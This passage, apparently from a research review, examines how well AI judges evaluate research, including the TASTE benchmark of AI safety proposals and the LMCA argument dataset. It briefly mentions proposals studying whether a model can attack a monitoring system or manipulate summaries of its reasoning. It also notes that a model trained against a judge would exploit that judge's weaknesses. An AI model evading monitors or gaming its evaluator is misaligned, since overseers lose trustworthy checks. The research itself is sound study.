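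The models still had weaknesses. The strongest experts measured early on how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated experiments to check for chance variation. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most were known recipes or combinations of known parts, and none had a major component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either.

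In a separate test from the same study that bears more directly on AI judges, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs, given each experiment's description and the earlier results. A simple baseline is to assume that each score will equal the last one. Even the best possible forecast would have some error, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different scores. Models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and this minimum error, and on the current trend will not close 90% of it until around October 2030.

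A model can use experiments more efficiently than experts even when its predictions of single results are mediocre, because it sees the result of each experiment and can drop ideas that do poorly. A funder reading proposals gets no such feedback before committing money, so its position is closer to that of the model in the prediction test. TasteVal also fixes the research problem in advance, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose one.

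### When no score settles the matter

All of these judges and agents worked towards a score that somebody had already chosen. A judge may correctly predict which of two jailbreak defences will do better on a benchmark, but that doesn't show whether the benchmark resembles the attacks that matter, or whether research on jailbreaks deserves funding more than research on some other problem.

Chen and colleagues found a case where two reasonable measures disagreed. In one extra run on sycophancy, the agents could test only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. The winning method beat the ordinary run's winner on the benchmarks. But it did worse in audits, where another model invents new situations and talks to the trained model over several turns, and was barely better there than no training. A forecaster who knew the benchmark scores exactly would have chosen the method that did worse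 in the audits. This was a single run, and for power seeking the more surprising method did much better in the audits, so the result doesn't show that benchmarks are usually misleading.

The check on general abilities also had gaps. All ten winning models scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. They all passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. Someone who cared about that ability might have ranked the methods differently.

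On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models what to work on but hid the score used to measure success. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never had to work without the score, so the results don't show that they would have done better than the models under the same conditions. The models usually responded by building their own tests, but the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

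Even that version had a correct score, which alignment's hard-to-supervise tasks may lack. Applicants to an alignment fund also tend to ask different questions from one another. One might test whether a monitor catches models that hide their reasoning, while another might study how training shapes a model's goals. No benchmark ranks those two projects against each other, and the thousands of pairs used to train these forecasters include no comparisons of that kind.

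## Judges trained on citations and journal decisions

When researchers choose which papers to cite and editors choose which to accept, they often compare work that no benchmark can rank. Several teams have trained AI judges on records of these decisions, which are far larger than any set of experimental results. But a judge that can predict which papers a field will reward may still be unable to tell which papers deserve that recognition.

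### Learning from citation counts

Tong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built the largest training set of this kind. They started with 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, so that neither had an advantage from its age or the size of its field. They kept a pair only if the better-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count, so a paper with 30 citations could be paired only with one that had 21 or fewer. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

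The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which has more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. The model made eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt received a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning.

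The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training set. The citation gaps were wider, with the better-cited paper having at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. As in the forecasting studies, an answer counted only if the judge gave it with the pair shown in both orders. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B, an open model.

| Test | Before training | After training |
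|---|---|---|
| Main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers posted after the model's release | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology papers from another website | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, so the training brought a fairly small model up to about the level of an existing frontier model. Much of the smallest model's improvement had little to do with judging papers. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 5% before training, far below the 25% expected from coin flips, so it must usually have chosen papers by position. Learning to give the same answer in both orders could by itself have raised its score to 50%, and its score after training was 61.9%.

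The judge's memory helps it with older papers. When it correctly chose Open3D, a software library from 2018, over a method from the same month, its reasoning mentioned the library's wide adoption and a figure of over 10,000 citations. Nobody reading a proposal has that information. Papers posted after the model's release are a better test, and the gain on them was just as large. But Tong and colleagues counted the 2025 papers' citations in July 2026, so this test measures popularity over 7 to 18 months, not long-term influence.

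The test on reviewers' scores was easy because it paired submissions from the top tenth with submissions from the bottom tenth. The attention test used Altmetric scores, which count mentions in news, social media and similar places. Tong and colleagues take the high accuracy on both tests as evidence that the judge has learned something general about scientific value. The judge could instead have learned what attracts attention, which would help on all of these tests.

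### Using the judge to train a proposer

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train a second model to propose ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas as abstracts. The judge compares the ideas, and training makes the model more likely to write ideas like the ones the judge preferred.

To evaluate the trained proposer, the team asked three other language models whether its idea or one from the same model before training would be cited more. By majority vote, they chose the trained proposer's idea 81.5% of the time. When the team repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the proposer still won 73.0% of the time. Learning from citations therefore accounts for only 8.5 points of the improvement, or 12.5 points when the starting papers were newer.

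Nobody carried out the ideas, and some of the abstracts described successful experiments that never happened. Si and colleagues found that AI-written ideas lost their lead once researchers tried them, so a win in this kind of contest is weak evidence that an idea is good.

### Learning from journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) criticise citations as a label because they take years to accumulate and depend partly on a journal's prestige and an author's connections. They instead trained their judges on which journal had published each paper. Their most detailed tests concern management research, where they sorted 19 journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited.

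The test used 30 recent articles from each tier, reduced to pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. The judge had to name each pitch's tier. Four models trained on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled only with its tier.

| Who judged the 120 pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven | 38.8% |
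| 48 journal editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of those experts | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

The experts' vote is a low standard. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the 41.6% excludes 31 pitches with tied votes.

The frontier models did badly partly because they put the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. Six of the eleven never rated any pitch as limited, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. They did much better when Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier. GPT-5.2 was right on 78.7% of pairs, while GPT-4.1 was right on 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. A funder needs a ranking, so the fine-tuned model's lead of about 6 points over GPT-5.2 is more relevant than the 28-point lead that the best fine-tuned model had over the frontier average on the tier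 task. The experts never tried the pairs task, but they might have done better on it too, since they agreed moderately on the order of the pitches and hardly agreed on exact tiers.

Fine-tuning also made the models' confidence a useful guide to their accuracy. Their accuracy averaged 94.6% across management and seven other social sciences on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using such models to sort the clear cases and leaving the uncertain ones to people.

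It is less clear what the models had learned. Some journals specialise, so a model could get many tiers right by learning which subjects appear in which journals. Gong and colleagues argue against such explanations because untrained models scored close to chance. But a model could learn to connect subjects with tiers from the thousands of labelled examples used in training, so the untrained models' low scores don't rule this out. When the pitches were shortened further, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. At least the smaller model had therefore depended heavily on details of the text.

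The labels also reflect more than the idea, because editors accept or reject complete papers, including the methods and results that Gong and colleagues removed. An excellent question with a disappointing answer may end up in a minor journal, and the judge is then trained to rate that question as poor.

### A harder test of foresight

*TastyBench*, a small benchmark from 2025, gave much less encouraging results. Its creators searched for papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning. They kept 38 that aimed to improve mathematics, coding or reasoning and had at least 20 citations. For each paper, they fitted a straight line to the citation count over the first 15 months,

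citations(t) = a + bt,

and ranked the papers by b, the number of new citations per month.

A language model then rewrote each abstract as a paragraph on the core idea, leaving out the results. Judges compared the ideas in pairs, and the team turned their choices into Elo ratings and correlated these with the citation ranking. The team tried three prompts. It asked which project a researcher should pursue in the first, added that the researcher cared only about gaining citations quickly in the second, and asked only which paper had gained citations faster in the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking, whichever prompt the team used. Longer summaries of the methods helped little. Gemini's correlation reached 0.525 when it read the papers' full introductions and methods sections, but these often discuss the results.

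With 38 papers, a judge with no skill would score between about −0.32 and 0.32 in 95% of such tests, so the benchmark could easily miss a modest ability. It also has no human scores for comparison. The team concludes only that these models don't have superhuman taste, and calls citation speed a flawed measure.

The *TastyBench* results probably differ from those of Tong and colleagues more because of the tests than because of the models. Tong and colleagues compared papers with very different citation counts, and their judge read abstracts that often reported results. The *TastyBench* papers all covered similar subjects and had done reasonably well, and the judges usually saw no results. A funder choosing among good proposals is in much the same position as the *TastyBench* judges. NIH reviewers' scores also predicted citations poorly among applications that had already scored well.

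### Whether this is taste

Gong and colleagues make the fullest argument that models can learn research judgment from citations and journal decisions. Experienced researchers can recognise promising work without being able to state the rules they use, an ability philosophers call tacit knowledge. Any one reviewer is unreliable, but a field makes thousands of choices, and many individual errors cancel out. Models can learn to predict those choices from examples, and Gong and colleagues argue that a model that does so has recovered the judgment behind them.

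One result seems to support the idea that this knowledge is hard to put into words. A model that Gong and colleagues trained to reason before naming a tier scored only 40.3%, well below the models that simply learned the labels. But Tong and colleagues' judge also reasons before it answers and did well, so the low score may be due to the training method.

There is strong evidence that models can predict a field's choices. It is weaker evidence that they have taste, because even a large record of those choices reflects preferences that researchers share, including fashions. Tong and colleagues avoid this problem only by defining taste in terms of long-term impact and measuring impact by citations. A model that forecasts citations well has taste by that definition, but a funder wants to know which work deserves the effort.

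Citations partly reflect usefulness, since people cite the tools and methods they use, but they also reward well-known names, popular subjects and ideas that are easy to build on. AI judges in the study by Tong and colleagues gave all three as reasons for their choices. The trained judge preferred Google's report on Gemini 2.5 to a paper on extracting information from text partly because of Google's "brand power". It chose a report on the Kimi k1.5 model over a formally verified learning method, which it called rigorous but niche. GLM-5, one of the models that evaluated the proposer, favoured an idea because other researchers could adopt it with little effort. The forecasts behind the first two choices were correct, so even accurate citation forecasts can direct money towards fame and popularity.

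Tong and colleagues checked whether their results were due to famous authors. They compared papers that shared a computer-science professor, a subfield and a publication quarter, and in a separate test they matched papers by topic. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge must also use other cues, which could include a fashionable method or a memorable name.

In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) searched for such cues in two small language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that often match a recognisable concept. A simple classifier using these features distinguished highly cited computer-science papers from rarely cited ones 65% to 72% of the time. Its main features included signs that a paper was a survey and the names of technologies such as big data and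 cloud computing. McCoubrey and colleagues connect these features with how easily other researchers find a paper. Their classifier is much simpler than the judge Tong and colleagues trained, and that judge may rely on different features.

Popularity is also a poor guide to where extra money will help. If fifty teams are already working on a subject, a paper on it may gain many citations even though another team would have published the same result a month later. A funder gains more from useful work that nobody else would do.

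Suppose a researcher proposes to spend a year checking whether a widely used honesty test still works on models that can tell they are being tested. The researcher would train several open models to lie, run the test on each, and count how many lies it misses. If the test fails, developers who relied on it will have to redo their safety assessments. But the proposal offers no new method or record score, and if the test works, few people will need to cite the paper. A judge trained on citations would probably rank it below a proposal for a general framework for self-improving safety agents, and might well be right about which paper would be cited more.

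Journal decisions avoid some of these problems, since editors decide on a paper before it has any citations. But Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Models like these could also narrow a field's range of topics if many funders used them.

### Training data in a young field

Alignment has few settled verdicts for a judge to learn from. The benchmark of AI safety proposals by Baig and colleagues contains 92 labelled pairs, while Tong and colleagues had almost 8,000 times as many. Gong and colleagues needed only about 2,000 to 5,600 examples per field, which is a more realistic target, but they could rely on journal rankings that those fields had used for years. Alignment has no comparable ranking, many of its papers are too recent to have a meaningful citation count, and some work appears only in blog posts.

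A judge for alignment research could be trained on decisions from other fields, but the models trained on management pitches predicted the right tier only 32% to 38% of the time in the other social sciences. The citation judge transferred better from computer science to physics. Alignment is closer to the rest of machine learning than physics is, so a citation judge trained on machine learning papers would probably predict the citations of alignment papers fairly well. It would also share the field's preference for new methods and high benchmark scores.

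Older verdicts also make worse training data. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020, its accuracy on recent ones was 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The model had learned a lower standard from the older data and rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional. Alignment researchers study systems that change every few months, so their verdicts may go out of date faster.

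Funders could train a judge on their own records, which, unlike journal archives, include rejections. But the judge would learn only what one set of reviewers liked.

Another approach is to ask individual researchers directly. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in quantum research, where public reviews are also scarce. Its system scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, with initial weights learned from how the field received earlier work. It then adjusts the weights to one researcher using only 15 comparisons. The seven researchers who took part sometimes disagreed about which proposal in a pair they preferred, especially when each was stronger on a different criterion. If alignment researchers differ in the same way, a single label for each pair would hide a disagreement about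 priorities that the funder has to settle.

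## How AI judges perform on AI safety proposals and arguments

AI judges can learn to predict benchmark scores, citations and journal tiers, but few researchers have tested whether they can pick good alignment proposals. Baig and colleagues tested this with their benchmark, TASTE, in which a model has to predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' preferences are the only labels.

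### 135 proposals and ten researchers

The team started with 93 proposals written by staff at Anthropic, AISI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read the proposals and wrote questions that could have prompted them. One question was why defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. The team added some of its own and kept 45 questions.

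Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, graded them and kept 20. An AI agent, with some human guidance, chose the final three. The agent favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, which the team thought made the selection better but less novel. Opus 4.6 then rewrote each chosen proposal in 200 to 250 words. One of the 135 final proposals is to test whether a model attacks a monitoring system more successfully after reading transcripts of its earlier sessions inside that system.

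Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (something a full-time safety researcher might propose) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each proposal took about ten minutes, six for solo judging and four for discussion.

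### How often the researchers agreed

Two pairs of researchers discussed each question separately, so the team could compare each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a stricter test than agreement within a pair, since discussion in NIH panels increased agreement within each panel but not between panels. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal.

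| Confidence of the researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion alone didn't increase agreement. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion. Even for those judgments, the rise from 59% to 68% could be luck, because each figure is based on only 60 to 75 comparisons.

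Discussion looks more useful when the team counted only strong-confidence judgments in which the researcher also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Agreement among these judgments rose from 46% before discussion to 83% after it for proposals answering the same question, and from 59% to 79% for proposals answering different questions. The first increase rests on about 20 comparisons at each stage, and the second on many overlapping comparisons of the same proposals, but both are too large to dismiss easily. Discussion may help people recognize which of their opinions deserve confidence, even if it doesn't improve their opinions in general.

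The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by main cause:

- different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise (23%)
- different weights on importance, tractability and novelty (21%)
- one researcher misreading the proposal (17%)
- one researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work (9%)
- text that confused both researchers (6%)
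- uncertainty about how far the proposal had to answer its question (5%)
- other causes (19%).

Clearer writing, more time and a literature search might remove about a third of these disagreements, but not the 44% that came from different expectations and priorities. In one case, two researchers discussed a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model. One valued it as a simple first step and the other found it unoriginal, and they kept their rankings even though they understood each other's reasons.

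### The human score of 77%

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances. The final 92 pairs cover 50 proposals. Six of the ten researchers supplied all the labels, and one researcher supplied 38 of them.

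Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77% on these pairs. In many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal at random from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The two scores could therefore come from different researchers. The team then counted how often the proposal favoured by the label had the higher drawn score. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the labels was 83%.

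A judge could in principle do better than 77%, because both the labels and the strangers' scores contain mistakes. Suppose each pair has an answer most researchers would accept, and the label and the strangers' scores each match it 87% of the time, independently. They would then agree with each other 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of the time, but a judge that always picked the majority answer would match the label 87% of the time.

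The estimate also depends on four proposals, which account for 40 of the 92 pairs. Human agreement on the other 52 is only about 70%.

### Nineteen models

The team tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. They gave each model the researchers' scoring guide and asked it to predict the preference of the particular researcher who supplied the label. They averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the original questions.

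Fable 5 came first with 60%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. As a group, the scores look very much like guessing. They average 52% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Guessing on 92 pairs would produce the same spread, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average.

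Some results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. When it scored proposals one at a time, its score rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both settings. Fable 5 also scored 62% on the 52 pairs that exclude the four most common proposals. It trailed the researchers by 8 points on those pairs, instead of 17, but with so few pairs a gap of that size could be due to chance.

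Even if the 60% figure is correct, the judge is weak. On randomly drawn pairs, 60% accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 0.31 with the researchers' scores. The pairs tested should have been easier than random ones, because a confident researcher had scored the two proposals in each pair far apart.

Giving models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments had mixed effects. With examples and the scoring guide, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' written reasons suggest they often learned crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

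These results may already be out of date, because the 19 models did not include Claude Opus 5.5, which Jaffe and Sherburn found more efficient than experts at choosing experiments.

### When both proposals answer the same question

The models had particular trouble with the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

| Judge | All 92 pairs | Different questions, shown (74 pairs) | Same question, shown (18 pairs) | Same question, hidden (18 pairs) |
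|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Other researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | – |

Fable 5's figure for the remaining pairs is 31%. Calculating it from the model's 60% overall and 69% on different questions would give about 23%, which is too low because the 69% comes only from prompts that showed the questions, while the 60% also includes prompts that hid them.

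Scores this far below 50% suggest that the models were consistently favouring something the researchers didn't. The scoring guide says that every proposal answers its question well enough and that judges should focus on the content. But when Fable 5 classified the models' written reasons, 42% of those for same-question pairs were based mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs.

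Hiding the question raised the five models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points, to about 47%. The bias may therefore explain why they did worse than chance, but not why they fell so far short of the researchers' 82%. These figures are rough, because 17 points is only about three of the 18 pairs. A funder with a narrow call for proposals would still benefit from checking whether its judge simply favours the proposals that follow the call most closely.

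### Importance and novelty

Baig and colleagues also asked these five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. A model usually preferred the proposal it judged more important (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but its judgments of importance correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23).

The models' novelty ratings matched the researchers' preferences much better, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, but were only weakly related to the models' own overall choices. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a judge that always picked the proposal it rated as more novel would be right on about 65% to 72% of the pairs, which is better than Fable 5's overall verdict. The rule needs testing on new pairs before use, because it was found by searching for biases in the same data. The proposals had also passed a filter that favoured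 resemblance to existing work, which may have made the remaining novelty unusually attractive. And when Jiang compared AI-generated ideas with later publications, ideas that an AI judge had rated as more novel tended to score lower.

### Whether the comparison was fair

In an online discussion of TASTE, one commenter pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. Since the researchers' agreement was close to chance before they talked, the commenter doubted the conclusion that models do worse than people. A team member accepted both facts and said a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

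The figures support the commenter. Before discussion, researchers with strong confidence and a two-point score gap agreed on only 59% of pairs with different questions. The models were tested on different pairs and labels, so this figure isn't directly comparable to Fable 5's 69%. But it gives little reason to think one researcher working alone would beat the best model.

The commenter suggested a debate between several models, which still seems worth testing. The team member argued against this, saying that a good reasoning model should make better use of extra thinking time. That may be true of Fable 5, but most of the models did not improve reliably with more reasoning.

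Another commenter thought the evaluation was too limited on both sides. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote fairly short answers and could not search the web. Some disagreements arose because a researcher didn't know about earlier work, so a literature search would probably help both people and models.

Another objection was that developers could use the benchmark to train research taste in general, which would also speed up work on more capable AI. The team member doubted that such training would transfer easily, and added that the benchmark is small and that its main contribution is a way of collecting better labels. But the team member acknowledged the risk that if researchers build many such benchmarks, developers could use them to find training methods that do transfer.

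### Two AI-written proposals in a real selection round

Baig and colleagues also describe an informal trial from December 2025. An AI system wrote 40 proposals on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even in adversarial situations. The team chose two, edited their format and style, and submitted them for the fellowship's January cohort without telling the selectors that an AI had written them.

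One proposal, on changing how models lay out their reasoning so that it better reflects how they reach their answers, ranked last. The other, on whether a monitored model could manipulate another model's summaries of its reasoning, ranked 37th out of 74. None of the selectors noticed that an AI had written either one.

Two proposals are too few to show how good AI-written proposals are on average, especially since people picked them from 40. In a separate comparison, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. They also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even result may be mostly noise. Baig and colleagues conclude that a model can produce proposals comparable to human ones if people put effort into prompting it and then select from the results, at least as judged by researchers with up to 30 minutes to review them. They attribute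 this partly to the limits of quick reviews and partly to the model's real ability.

### Guessing the next experiment

Another informal test, also posted online, examined whether models can plan the experiments that would make a finding convincing. Its author took four recent alignment papers, hid everything but the main finding, and asked seven models to propose up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked which of the hidden experiments the models had proposed.

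Between them, the models guessed all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. Fable 5 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model. A good experiment that the original researchers never ran counted as a miss, so a low score doesn't necessarily show poor research taste.

A commenter also found an error in the data. The first version reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper that came out two months after the model did. The author agreed that the memory check was poor and ran a different one. The commenter didn't think the error invalidated the main results, but worried that the sample of papers was small and that better prompts might have improved the models' performance.

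### Judging arguments

Some alignment research consists mainly of arguments, and Carlsmith considers this conceptual work the hardest kind to evaluate. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, argue that rating an argument on a conceptual question is easier than settling the question. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection to it misses the point.

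The LMCA dataset consists of short texts that defend a position and critiques of those texts, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts give each critique an overall rating from 0 to 1 and also rate features such as whether its claims are correct and whether it attacks a central part of the position.

One text presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because that premise only reports what she believes. Three experts rated the critique between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, since calling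 all her beliefs true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

#### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA now has 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine it with two other tests:

index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench.

ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for instance whether it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench contains multiple-choice questions about decision theory, including cases where a model has to predict its own behaviour or deal with copies of itself.

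According to the research group Epoch AI, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. The maximum for the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 20 + 20).

In August 2026, Opus 5 had the highest index score, at 73.6. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least (73.6 − 40) ÷ 0.6 = 56, a correlation of 0.56 with the experts. Cooper and colleagues report that index scores have risen steadily since late 2024 and loosely estimate that LMCA will start to reach its limit around August 2027.

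#### One rater and some giveaways

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the critiques, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with Cooper's views. To check how far others agreed, three to five more people rated each of 52 critiques sampled at random from an earlier version of the dataset. On an error measure where 0 means identical ratings, their initial ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17.

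After seven to eight hours of discussion, only three large disagreements remained. The raters came to agree on the strength of one critique while still disagreeing about whether its conclusion was correct. This supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. The raters' agreement is weaker evidence that outsiders would give the same ratings, because most of the raters had built the dataset together and the final average included their own revised scores.

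A judge might also do well on LMCA by recognising who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues note that the AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the team's long critiques are almost always strong.

Letting models reason longer made little difference on the earlier version. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn long reasoning mainly from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over well to arguments. This could also help explain why only Fable 5 improved reliably with more reasoning on TASTE.

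### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a judge by fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on LMCA. The model rated each critique with a digit from 0 to 9, without written reasoning. The final score was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Training moved these probabilities towards the expert's rating and penalised near misses less than large errors.

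The team tested the judge on pairs of critiques of the same text. Each pair that the judge ranked in the wrong order added the gap between the two expert ratings to its error, so ranking a worthless critique above an excellent one added the most. The team split the dataset into training and test sets in five ways, and the fine-tuned judge beat the original model every time. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. In one of the five splits, longer training on just 262 critiques cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

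Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, particularly AI-written ones. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The table shows how many of these each version of the judge rated 0.9 or higher.

| Nearly worthless critiques | Number | High marks before training | High marks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Human-written | 42 | 10% | 0% |

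The original model may have scored fluent, confident writing as if it were good reasoning. But the comparison probably exaggerates how much the model overrates AI writing, since Cooper and colleagues added some AI-written critiques because other AI judges disagreed about them or rated them highly.

The fine-tuned judge kept its advantage when the team reworded the critiques, so it hadn't simply memorised phrases. The team accepts that the judge could still be using cues that rewording doesn't remove. They also expect that a model trained to score well with such a judge would exploit the judge's weaknesses.

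It's encouraging that a few hundred ratings were enough, since alignment has so few labels. Disagreement among researchers is probably a bigger obstacle to training a similar judge of proposals than a lack of ratings. The data behind TASTE include more than 1,000 overall scores for its 135 proposals, but because the researchers disagreed, much of what a model learned from their scores would be noise.

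### Why Opus 5 does well on arguments but not on proposals

In August 2026, Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index but scored close to chance on TASTE. Part of the difference may come from TASTE's instructions, which told it to predict the opinion of a particular researcher it had almost no information about. When Baig and colleagues asked for its own judgment instead, Opus 5 scored 62%, slightly above Fable 5. A funder would normally ask for the judge's own opinion, so 62% may be the more relevant score. But changing the instructions raised some models' scores and lowered others', and Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, also reached 62%. With only 92 pairs, Opus 5's improvement could easily be due to chance.

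The two tests also contain very different material. LMCA includes many nearly worthless critiques, and their style may reveal who wrote them. In TASTE, the same model wrote every proposal in the same format, so style provides few clues. AI graders had also already removed most of the proposals they considered weak. The remaining ones may differ mainly in ways that AI judges struggle to detect, which would make TASTE harder for models than an ordinary pool of applications.

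Another difference is that one researcher rated nearly all of LMCA, while the TASTE labels come from six people whose priorities differed. LMCA therefore gives a judge a fairly consistent target, even if some of that researcher's views are unusual.

Finally, checking a critique takes less outside knowledge than comparing proposals. A reader needs only the argument and some careful thought to see that the objection to Aunt Dahlia's first premise fails. To compare two alignment proposals, a reader also has to know what others have tried, predict whether a technique will work on future models, and decide how much the answer would matter. If this is the main reason for the difference, an AI judge should be better at finding flaws in a proposal's reasoning than at choosing between two sound proposals. Its ability to find flaws would still need testing on real applications, because the judges that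 Ho and colleagues studied approved most of the weak experimental designs they saw.

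## How an AI judge can distort what gets proposed and funded

Errors that an AI judge repeats in every round do more damage than random ones, because they steer money away from some kinds of work, and applicants who notice will propose less of that work. These errors can arise because the judge has fixed biases, because applicants tailor their proposals to it, or because it can assess only some kinds of work.

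### Which flaws cost an applicant marks

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in real grant applications to see which ones an AI reviewer would notice. They took six computer-science proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, and made flawed versions using 42 kinds of flaw, such as a missing justification for costs or a vague description of the method.

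GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reviewed the damaged proposals in three ways: in a single pass, section by section, and as a council of five reviewers with different concerns, whose opinions a chair combined. Three other models then checked whether each review criticised the planted flaw or an obvious consequence of it. Overall, the reviews caught 21% of the flaws. The table counts a partial detection as half.

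| Planted flaw | Single pass | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the funding call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
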